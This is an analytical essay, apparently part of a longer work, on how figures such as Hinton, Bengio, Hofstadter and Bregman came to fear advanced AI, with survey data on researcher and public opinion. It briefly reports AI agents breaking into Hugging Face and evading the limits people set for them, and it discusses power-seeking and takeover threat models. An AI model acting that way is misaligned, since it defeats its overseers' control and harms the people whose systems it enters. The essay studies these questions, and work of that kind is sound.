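Bengio, summarising Hinton's argument, says that speech carries about 39 bits per second. A network with a trillion connection strengths, each stored in 16 bits, would take about 13,000 years to read aloud at that rate, but a fast link in a data centre could send it in about a minute. The gap is enormous, though the comparison exaggerates it, since many of those bits are redundant and people don't need to share every detail of their brains to teach each other something.

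Hinton compares such a system to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton also thinks the models contain a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, with far fewer connections than a brain. That suggested to him that their way of learning might be better than the brain's.

Digital computers have always been able to copy programs exactly, so Hinton could have made the argument about copies decades earlier. But the argument shows only that digital networks can share whatever they learn very efficiently. That isn't worrying unless they learn something worth having, and PaLM convinced him that they did. He says that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he believed brains were better. It therefore took both the demonstration and the argument to change his mind.

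Both pieces of evidence have weaknesses. Google chose which jokes to publish, and it gave PaLM two worked examples before each one. The model was also trained on a huge amount of text, which surely included people explaining jokes. Digital networks may be better than brains at storing and sharing knowledge, but they are worse at learning from little material. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on. The evidence could mean that digital intelligence is "a much better form of intelligence", or only that it is a different form that is better at some things.

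Hinton's reasons for thinking that people might lose control of AI did not come from PaLM. In 2023, he argued that an AI able to set its own sub-goals would soon try to gain power, because power helps with almost any other goal. He compared this to a baby that keeps dropping its spoon to make its mother pick it up. He also said he knew only one case of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent: a baby controlling its mother. He had used the same example in the *New Yorker*'s *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), when he was already gloomy about controlling AI but did not expect human-level AI before 2070.

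The Spectator quotes his new estimate as "maybe twenty years, maybe five years". He had therefore changed his view of the timing premise by decades, but he had already accepted much of the control premise. This fits his remark that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to humanity, which suggests he already knew the argument.

When The Spectator pressed Hinton for a probability that AI would wipe out humanity, he said that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should give each 50%. But the answer this rule gives depends on how one counts the alternatives. If AI might destroy humanity, rule over it or remain under its control, each outcome gets a third. Hinton seemed to know that the figure was rough, since he called his reasoning "very sloppy". In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he said he hoped people might keep smarter machines benevolent,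 but added that they might not.

Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016, he predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against AI regulation, gives his explanation for the error. Cheaper readings led hospitals to perform more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a single former student, who disliked people and did nothing but read scans. He misjudged hospitals, but he still thinks AI is taking over the reading of scans. The case for concern depends on forecasts of both what neural networks will be able to do and how that will affect society, and outsiders have more reason to trust him on the first than on the second.

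### Bengio: the estimate of timing changed first

Bengio had known the case for concern since 2019, when he read the preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He writes that he understood Russell's arguments intellectually but had several reasons for not acting on them. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also expected human-level AI to work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

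All of these reasons depend on human-level AI being a long way off. If it is close, there is less time for the benefits to come first, and it will probably resemble the systems that already exist. Bengio's whole case for waiting therefore failed once he revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive.

When Bengio searched ChatGPT for failures, he was most interested in what psychologists call system 2, the slow and deliberate reasoning that people use for long division but not for recognising a face. He had spent years trying to give neural networks this ability. He found questions that made ChatGPT incoherent, which suggested that it was still far from reasoning this way. Within a month or two, though, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. He had not expected a machine to come so close to passing the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person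 in written conversation.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned noticeably better. Bengio and other researchers had published arguments that neural networks lacked certain ingredients for deliberate reasoning. But he thought it likely that OpenAI had not fundamentally changed the design and had only used more computing power and more or better data. If that alone brought so much progress, fewer ingredients might be missing than they had thought.

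Bengio's other reason came from his own research. He had been working for more than two years on a new way to train large networks, which he thought might close the remaining gap by supplying the one important part GPT-4 lacked. Readers can try GPT-4 themselves but can't judge how close his research was to success, and researchers tend to think well of their own projects. His belief that it might work may still help explain why GPT-4 changed his views more than it changed other experts' views.

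His new estimate, with 90% confidence, was that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043 counting from 2023. His old estimate had also allowed for twenty years, but the new range no longer extended to centuries, and he lost the comfort he had taken from that possibility.

The control premise came later in his account. His worry grew during the winter and spring, and he signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He noticed that people could cheaply retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes. He also noticed AutoGPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent acting on the internet. Then he "started reading more about AI safety" and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. ChatGPT gave him a reason to return to a literature he had known about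 for four years, but no chatbot demonstrated this conclusion to him.

Someone who is already frightened is likely to find a book about danger convincing. Bengio admits that biases probably affect his thinking and writes that he often thinks about his 20-month-old grandson. But he also had a strong reason to resist the conclusion that advanced AI is dangerous, because it meant that his life's work might be harmful.

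Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached the same or very similar conclusions without talking to each other. They also gave the same range for when AI would outperform people at all tasks. Their agreement is somewhat more impressive if they reached it separately, but less than it sounds, because they had worked on the same technology for decades and were reacting to the same few products. If those products were misleading, they would have misled both men in the same way. By the summer of 2023, Bengio was also borrowing from Hinton, citing a talk Hinton gave that May for the argument about digital copies.

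### Hofstadter: an old fear with a new date

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won the Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a mind can arise from matter. He always thought machines could have minds in principle, but he thought they would need something as complicated as a brain, which he believed was hundreds of years away.

In the book, Hofstadter doubted that a program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it, because he thought that playing so well would require general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Hofstadter decided that chess was more mechanical than he had realised.

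Hofstadter found music harder to dismiss. In the 1990s he came across Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program the composer David Cope had begun in 1981. It broke a composer's works into fragments and recombined them into new pieces in the same style. Hofstadter played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas at his piano and was deeply troubled. Later, at the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by Cope's program, and asked the audience which was which. Many of the teachers there got it wrong. A vote on two pieces is a very small test. Cope had also worked on the program for years and used Chopin's own music as its material, but Hofstadter had said he would have staked his life on his view of music.

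Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and Hofstadter's former doctoral student, describes a May 2014 meeting at Google in her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). Hofstadter told about twenty of the company's engineers that he was "terrified". They seemed puzzled, since several of them expected human-level AI within thirty years and looked forward to it. Mitchell explains that he worried less about machines becoming malicious than about creativity and feeling proving too easy to produce. He feared that what he valued most in people would turn out to be "a bag of tricks".

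That is a fear about what people are worth, and someone could have it without expecting any catastrophe. Hofstadter also had a second worry at the time. He had read Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who alarmed Bill Joy in a hotel bar. He had also organised conferences about Kurzweil's ideas, including one at Stanford in April 2000 where Joy spoke. He was very sceptical of Kurzweil's dates but thought they might be right, in which case people would be "relics".

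In public, Hofstadter usually sounded much calmer. In June 2022, he and a colleague published an article in *The Economist* about questions that had fooled GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They asked the model when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a date. Hofstadter thought the model didn't understand what it was saying.

A year later, in the podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, Kim asked Hofstadter what worried him. He described a "traumatic experience" in which his core beliefs were collapsing. He had once expected AI to take hundreds of years. Part of him now thought five years, part of him twenty, and part of him had no idea. He thought about it every day, and it depressed him.

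Hofstadter was impressed by ChatGPT, but he also judged it by an old standard of his own. In the 1960s, he had written a program that produced random grammatical sentences, and had asked himself why its words meant nothing while his did. He decided that symbols have meaning when they keep track of things in the world, consistently and over a long time. ChatGPT's words increasingly seemed to do this, although it still talked nonsense at times, as when it claimed to prove that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1. He hated the result, but his standard required him to grant its words some meaning, and from there he felt himself sliding towards granting it ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness.

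He was also surprised that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals pass in only one direction. This was a slight overstatement. A language model's signals run one way while it computes each word, but the program feeds that word back in before computing the next, which creates a kind of loop. Language models still seriously weakened his expectation that only something about as complicated as a brain could think.

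So in 2023 he was partly making an older fear public. Anyone who had only read his articles would have seen a sudden conversion, but Mitchell had heard him say "terrified" nine years before. His view of the timing premise had also changed a lot. In 2014 he thought Kurzweil's dates were probably wrong, and by 2023 he could no longer say so. He went less far on the control premise, saying only that it was conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, and he was at least as upset by the thought of machines making people insignificant. He compared AI to fire and suspected that people had already set the forest alight, but he did not ask for much action.

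Hofstadter's alarm was not wholly independent of Hinton's. He told Kim about an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. But Hinton told The Spectator, "I don't really have regrets." Both statements may accurately reflect what Hinton felt on different days, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on a single interview.

### People who saw the same systems and did not convert

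Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell all know the technology well and watched the same progress as Hinton and Bengio, but none of the three had come to share their view by 2026.

LeCun rejects both premises. He thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text, which leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He calculates that a four-year-old, after about 16,000 waking hours, has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as a large language model takes in from text. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most visual data is repetitive and blind children become intelligent too.

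One of his predictions has failed. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a far more powerful language model would never learn it. Little more than a year later, GPT-4 answered such questions correctly. That should have reduced his confidence in this argument, though it doesn't refute his general view.

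On control, LeCun says the wish to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence, so designers don't have to build it in. Hinton would reply that a machine could seek power without that wish if power were useful for its other goals. They disagree about an argument, and neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 settled it. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI around models of the physical world. He has staked his career on language models being the wrong approach, which suggests he believes it, but he now also has a commercial reason to keep saying so.

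Marcus, a psychologist and the best-known critic of neural networks, published an article called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He argues that language models confuse plausible text with truth, and that reliable reasoning will need explicit rules and symbols as well as neural networks. Yet in 2023 he signed the same open letter as Bengio and asked the US Senate to regulate AI. His main worry is that companies will put unreliable systems into everything and that people will use them to spread lies on a huge scale, which doesn't require a very capable machine. So GPT-4 alarmed him without persuading him that human-level AI was near.

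Mitchell left the 2014 meeting confused. She had found Kurzweil's books largely ridiculous and did not expect human-level AI in a hundred years, let alone thirty. The engineers' confidence made her ask whether she was underestimating the machines, and that question led to her book. She still concluded that human-level AI was a very hard problem, because computer hardware had improved exponentially but people's understanding of intelligence had not. This was a good reply to Kurzweil, who based his argument on hardware. GPT-4 weakened her reply, because engineers got better results from more hardware without understanding intelligence much better.

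She also disputes the control premise. In 2019, she replied in the *New York Times* to Russell's *Human Compatible*, which Bengio had read as a preprint. She thought a machine far more intelligent than people would have the common sense to see what they meant by an instruction. Defenders of the premise answer that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. The book led neither of them to change course in 2019, and only Bengio later found ChatGPT and GPT-4 impressive enough to return to the argument.

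A person can also believe that AI is already extremely capable and still not fear it. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur whom Mounk interviewed in September 2026 in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. Yet he puts the risk of extinction from AI on a par with that of an alien invasion, and blames science fiction for the fear. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, expects AI to bring a change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. He isn't convinced of the danger either, as the title of Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us* indicates. More impressive demonstrations are unlikely to convince people like these, who already accept what such demonstrations show. They would need a better argument about control, or to see machines get out of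 control.

Some people have moved the other way. *True Confessions of an AI Flip Flopper*, published in The Fulcrum, is by someone who used to regard unlikely catastrophes as the most important issue in AI regulation and now worries mainly that people will miss out on AI's benefits. Journalists give such changes less attention than a Nobel laureate's resignation, so the well-known cases probably make changes of mind look more one-sided than they are.

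### Smith, Fukuyama and the machines that act

The first people convinced after ChatGPT's release were reacting to chatbots. By 2026, AI companies were selling agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Agents convinced some people whom ChatGPT had not.

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, wrote in early 2023 that language models would not destroy the human race. He reasoned that they could only talk, so they would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach them how to do it. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on his blog Noahpinion in February 2026, he says this was probably right about the models of the time, but he had overlooked that computer code is also a language. Code is even easier to learn than English in one respect, because a machine can check whether it works. Once models could write and run programs by themselves, they were no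 longer limited to persuasion.

This led him to a scenario he had not considered in 2023. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines in rich countries run on software, and Smith expects AI to write nearly all of it soon. A hostile AI could stop the machines, and he thinks the whole population would begin to starve within a few weeks. That seems too fast, since the world keeps several months of grain in storage, though getting it to people also depends on software. The weaker claim, that AI will soon be able to do enormous damage, is much easier to accept.

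An AI would also need a reason to do the damage, and Smith has not changed his mind much about whether it would have one. He still expects a sufficiently advanced AI to prefer peaceful coexistence. He also isn't especially worried about robots taking over, because robotics is still rudimentary. Coding agents gave him evidence of what AI could do if it turned against people, but not evidence that it would.

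When readers asked Smith why his latest post was so gloomy, he answered that his rabbit was sick. He says this explains the post's tone, but that he has become more afraid of catastrophe because of coding agents. Few converts separate their mood from their reasons in this way, and readers can't always tell the two apart.

Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who wrote *The End of History and the Last Man*, explained his change of mind in September 2026. He cited Anthropic's Mythos model and the break-in that OpenAI's agents had carried out that summer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He still finds human extinction far-fetched, but concern in the sense used here doesn't require expecting extinction, so he can still count as a convert. His doubt about extinction is also sensible if agents breaking into computers is what persuaded him, because a break-in shows that agents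 can get past the limits people set for them and do harm, which is far from showing that they could end humanity.

The break-in affected people with very different politics. In The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI*, a senior editor says that risks of this kind have made him "very worried in recent months". He agrees with Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist he normally attacks, that AI agents are not acting reliably. He calls this an embarrassing confession, since it puts him at odds with his magazine's executive director, so he is probably sincere. But he also quotes Klein as having best described his worry, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from the incident and how much from Klein.

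Books were still convincing people after AI became impressive. The newsletter writer thezvi, who shares the concern about AI, reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the US congressman Greg Casar became worried directly from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, before the Hugging Face break-in. After the break-in, and after an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Soares found it much easier to get meetings. He went to Washington to see one representative, and about six came through the room with urgent questions. They were not necessarily convinced, but the events had at least made them want to hear an argument published a year earlier.

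### Bregman and the forecasters who were right

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, used to believe critics who dismissed AI as a confidence trick. When he met young researchers who worked on rogue AI, he thought it was a waste of talent. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says he began to doubt the critics when machines kept learning things they were never supposed to learn, so he went back and compared what the two sides had predicted.

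His main example of a sceptic is Ed Zitron, who writes about the technology business. An engineer, Dan Luu, had checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found 25 wrong. In 2025, for instance, Zitron called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that Google's chief executive deserved to lose his job, but Gemini had 750 million users a year later.

Bregman's main example on the other side is Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2021, when the best language model still produced answers such as "a foot has two eyes", Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots, and that AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks. Both predictions came true. Kokotajlo later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills most of humanity in 2030. Bregman argues that progress is about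 five months ahead of that scenario.

Bregman was persuaded by testimony, though from people whose records he had checked. He had taken the sceptics' word, and he switched his trust to the other side when he saw how each had done. That is reasonable for someone who can't assess the technical arguments. Kokotajlo's predictions also deserve a good deal of credit, because he wrote them down in advance, they were specific, and most people would have thought them unlikely. He had no job in the industry and nothing to sell when he made them in 2021.

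A good forecasting record can still be luck. If a thousand people each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them would get all ten right and seem skilled at forecasting. Bregman picked his forecasters after he knew who had succeeded, which makes Kokotajlo's record look somewhat better than it is. Luck alone is still a poor explanation for that record, because Kokotajlo's predictions were much more detailed than ten yes-or-no answers. Bregman also made the comparison easy for Kokotajlo to win by matching him with Zitron instead of a harder opponent, such as LeCun or Mitchell.

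The larger problem is that the successful predictions were all about what AI would be able to do and how many people would use it. They support the timing premise. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting what AI more capable than people will do, because no such AI has ever existed. A weather forecaster who has been right about rain for ten years deserves some trust about tomorrow's rain, but much less about whether the dam will hold. In his concessions to the sceptics, Bregman also describes the forecasters as having been right about capabilities.

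Other writers think people should not let predictions move them so easily. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, written in the week after Coxon's warning spread, advises readers to ask who is making a prediction, what evidence they have and who profits if people believe it. She calls humanity's record of predicting disruptive technological events "abysmal". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* had just responded with only "Wow" when Hinton said it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

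These are good objections to believing people because of their jobs. They are weaker against Bregman's argument, since checking old predictions is one way to follow Véliz's advice. Her point about humanity's poor record applies to most forecasters, but Bregman argues that a few have done much better.

He may have been convinced earlier than the essay suggests. He published it on 11 November 2026 and cites two recent developments: hundreds of mathematical papers produced by an OpenAI model, and an outside investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative records that he gave the last of his BBC Reith Lectures at Stanford exactly a year earlier, and CBC's *Why AI needs limits so humans can flourish* (2026) describes that lecture as sounding the alarm over the existential risks of AI. The papers and the investigation therefore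 cannot have started his worry, though they may have strengthened it or given him better material for convincing others.

Bregman wants people to act as well as panic. In *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, a response to a video version of Bregman's essay, Foster (2026) finds it absurd that the answer to Armageddon is to phone a senator, join a protest and donate to safety organisations. The remedies do look small next to the threat, but one person's share of almost any political change is small, so this doesn't show that the threat is unreal or that the remedies are useless.

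### The cases side by side

The table compares these people with the earlier converts. The last column shows whether each person already knew the argument for concern, at least in outline, before the trigger. Most of the later converts did, but had put it aside because the machines seemed too weak or too far off. The label "demonstration-driven" is therefore slightly misleading for them. They saw something new, but they could tell what it might mean because somebody had already made the argument. The table includes Weizenbaum for comparison, though he was not a convert in the sense used here.

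| Person | Trigger | Premise that moved | Argument already known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Reasoning about automatic factories in 1944; the atomic bomb added urgency | Control, in stages, starting with misuse by people | No, he worked it out himself |
| Weizenbaum | People confiding in ELIZA | Neither, though it bears on how well people supervise machines | No |
| Good | Reflection on international competition, by 1998 | Control | Yes, he had written much of it |
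| Joy | A conversation with Kurzweil in 1998, then reading | Timing and control | Yes, he had dismissed it as science fiction |
| Yudkowsky | His own work on giving AI good values | Control | No, he largely worked it out himself |
| Tallinn | Yudkowsky's writing | Control | Apparently not |
| Hinton | PaLM explaining a joke, combined with his argument about digital copies | Timing | Yes, by 2015 |
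| Bengio | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Timing, then control through reading | Yes, since 2019 |
| Hofstadter | Cope's music program, then language models | Timing | Yes, by 2000 |
| Smith | Coding agents | Control, but only what AI would be able to do | Yes, he had argued against it in 2023 |
| Fukuyama | The Mythos model and the Hugging Face break-in | Probably control, short of extinction | Very likely |
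| Casar | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Probably control | Unclear |
| Bregman | Forecasters whose predictions came true | Timing, with control taken largely on trust | Yes, he had thought it a waste of talent |

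## Surveys taken before and after the demonstrations

After ChatGPT was released, AI researchers as a group came to expect human-level AI sooner, as Hinton and Bengio had. But in the first year they did not become more worried that it would lead to human extinction.

The best evidence for this comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey happened to run from June to early August, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey ran in October, seven months after GPT-4. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the two in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its main results.

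### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, covering two venues in 2022 and six from 2023 onwards. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This standard is stricter than human-level AI as used here, so the dates should, if anything, be later than those for human-level AI.

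Each person gave three probabilities, each for a different number of years, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 60. The surveyors fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The forecast date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

| | Mid-2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
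| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research higher priority | 68% | 70% | 72% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Little more than a year later, it had moved another thirteen years, to 2047. The new language models are the obvious candidate for what changed the field's opinion.

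The two rows of dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it is odd to expect machines to do every task better than people in 2047 but not every job until 2116. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ so much. They also found that the half of the 2023 respondents who estimated the probability for given years put the date for every task 34 years away, while the half who estimated the year for given probabilities put it 17 years away.

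So none of these dates deserves much trust as a forecast. The changes between surveys deserve more, because the questions were almost identical each time, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The wording probably affected the answers in much the same way in every survey. Even the more cautious half's estimate of 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years that the two halves together had given in 2022.

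Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. Researchers moved their forecasts earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year. The change was small partly because researchers already expected most of the tasks fairly soon, which left less room to bring them forward. But it also suggests that ChatGPT affected researchers' general sense of where the field was heading more than their opinion of what machines would do next.

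### Stated risk

In every survey, respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, after a year of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and open letters about extinction. The share of researchers giving this outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers also gave slightly lower probabilities to extremely good outcomes, so they seem to have moved towards the middle rather than becoming more optimistic.

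Some of the fall may not be real. Only 559 of the 738 people in the 2022 survey answered this question, because about a quarter didn't finish the survey, compared with 5% in 2023. If people who found such questions silly were more likely to give up, the 2022 average was too high. AI Impacts argues convincingly that dropping out had little effect on its results, but its figures are from 2023.

The surveys also asked more directly how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for 2023. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for December 2024.

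Across three versions of the question, the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. This is probably a real increase in worry, since samples of this size would seldom differ so much by chance, but it amounts to only about one researcher in twenty-five. The median estimate nevertheless doubled in fourteen months, from 5% to 10%, because people prefer round numbers. Many answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%, so the median stays at 5% until half the respondents say 10% or more, and then it jumps.

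Years and percentages are hard to compare, though proportions help a little. Between 2022 and 2023, the year of ChatGPT, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome also fell by about a third, so researchers expected the machines sooner but stated less risk. Between 2023 and 2024 the wait fell by another quarter, to 18 years, while the mean answer to the direct question about risk rose by about an eighth.

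When people are told to assume the machines will exist, the timing premise no longer affects their answer. The answer then depends mostly on the control premise, along with the chance that people use such machines to do something terrible. ChatGPT was much better evidence about timing than about control, so a researcher who changed her date but kept her 5% estimate may have responded sensibly.

A researcher who still put the risk at 5% but now expected advanced AI earlier would have more reason to act than before, because she would face the same risk sooner. One might also expect her to raise her estimate a little, since there would be less time to make the machines safe. Bengio reasoned roughly this way, but most of his colleagues apparently did not.

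A question added in 2023 may help explain why. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that some of the most advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median researcher gave ten of them at least an even chance. The exception was taking actions to gain power, which Carlsmith's version of the argument depends on. Many researchers had come to expect powerful machines fairly soon without accepting that they would try to take control.

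The answers also give slight evidence about whether researchers were persuaded by AI systems themselves or by one another. Hinton, Bengio and the signatories of the open letters warned about danger throughout 2023. If their warnings had been the main influence, researchers' estimates of the risk should have risen as their timelines shortened, but they didn't. In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, compared with 59% the year before. Researchers who believed this were not simply following their most worried colleagues. But Hinton and Bengio had also announced much shorter timelines, and some of their colleagues may have adopted those timelines without accepting the warnings about danger.

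### Whether researchers wanted action

Concern, as used here, includes the belief that the danger deserves action now, so an estimate of the chance of extinction isn't enough to show it. The share of researchers who wanted AI safety research to have higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and then only to 72% by the end of 2024. Most of the change happened before ChatGPT was released. Researchers had seen other impressive systems in those six years, and they had also read books like *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, so the figures don't show whether argument or demonstration caused the change. But they make it hard to argue that researchers ignored AI safety until ChatGPT came out.

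In 2023 Grace and colleagues also showed respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced machine gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally did not think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Many of them would side with Fermi in his disagreement with Szilard, taking a possibility seriously without thinking that much needed to be done about it yet.

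Their views on the speed of progress don't suggest much alarm either. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% in 2023 chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. By the end of 2024, 34% chose each. But the share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%, so a small group was becoming more worried while views in most of the field stayed the same.

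### Who answers the surveys

Between 83% and 90% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not take part. This would matter a great deal if worried people were more likely to answer, but AI Impacts addressed the problem well. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid people to take part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people gave the same median risk of 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject cannot have produced that figure.

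Comparing years also requires that the same sorts of people answered each time. The change from two venues to six could have changed the mix of respondents, but the 2023 respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest. I am less sure about 2024, because the response rate had fallen to 10%. Portfolio also reports that the surveyors thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. This matters for a study of how demonstrations affect belief, because those researchers see the strongest systems first.

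The December 2024 answers are also too old to show anything about the coding agents that alarmed Noah Smith, or about the incidents of 2026.

### The public and ChatGPT

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has repeatedly asked adults in the United States whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and 52% by August 2023.

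A rise of fourteen points in eight months is very large for a question of this kind, but the December figure shows that ChatGPT's release did not cause it immediately. Over a million people had tried ChatGPT by then, which would be less than 1% of American adults even if all of them were American. Most other Americans would learn about it from the news. Between December and August, the news also covered GPT-4, the letter asking for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google, and a one-sentence statement in which hundreds of experts compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's figures cannot separate the effects of these events.

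People's fear of AI does not seem to have come from using it. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered voters in which the third who said they had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest. The chatbots may have reassured them, or the people who tried AI may have been those who already liked the idea.

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI stopped rising after 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, although AI systems became far more capable over those two years. If public concern depended on what AI could do, it should have kept rising. People seem instead to have formed an opinion in 2023, when AI first became widely discussed, and kept it.

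Pew's question is also a poor measure of concern about advanced AI. People who expect to lose their jobs to a chatbot, or who are tired of fake photographs, can say they are more concerned than excited without ever having thought about machines escaping control. Even among researchers, who have heard more about that risk than most people, false information was the most common worry in the AI Impacts surveys. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% or less for the scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals.

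### The public and the incidents of 2026

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 found that 62% of American voters thought AI could get out of control and threaten humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic both happened between the two polls. If the polls are comparable, events that alarmed Fukuyama and led members of Congress to meet with Nate Soares made almost no difference to that share. A poll of voters can differ by a few points from a poll of all adults, so the comparison could hide a small change in either direction.

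Changes in opinion are also hard to detect with this question, because it is about whether AI *could* threaten humankind. A voter who thought the chance was 5% in 2025 and 40% after the break-in would say yes both times. Only people who used to think it impossible, or who had no opinion, can add to the total, and they may be the least likely to follow news about AI agents.

Another Reuters/Ipsos question did show a rise. In September 2026, 39% of adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. It was the highest figure since the pollsters began asking in March.

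The apparent three-point rise could easily be chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points either way. The margin for the difference between two polls of that size is about 4 points, because both polls can be off.

It also doesn't measure the effect of the break-in, which happened in July and was public knowledge before the August poll. The main events between the August and September polls were public statements. Coxon gave his warning, another Anthropic scientist put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, and the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. In the September poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about those calls. If the rise is real, these statements are at least as likely to have caused it as anything an AI system did. The question is about current harm, so the figure could rise because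 of electricity bills while fear of a future catastrophe stays the same.

### What the wording does

Two polls from the same week of September 2026 asked Americans about slowing AI down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Public First's poll for Politico asked 2,064 adults about pausing development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% were in favour, while 31% wanted development to continue unabated. Opposition was more than twice as high in the Politico poll, which asked about a stronger measure and offered a definite alternative.

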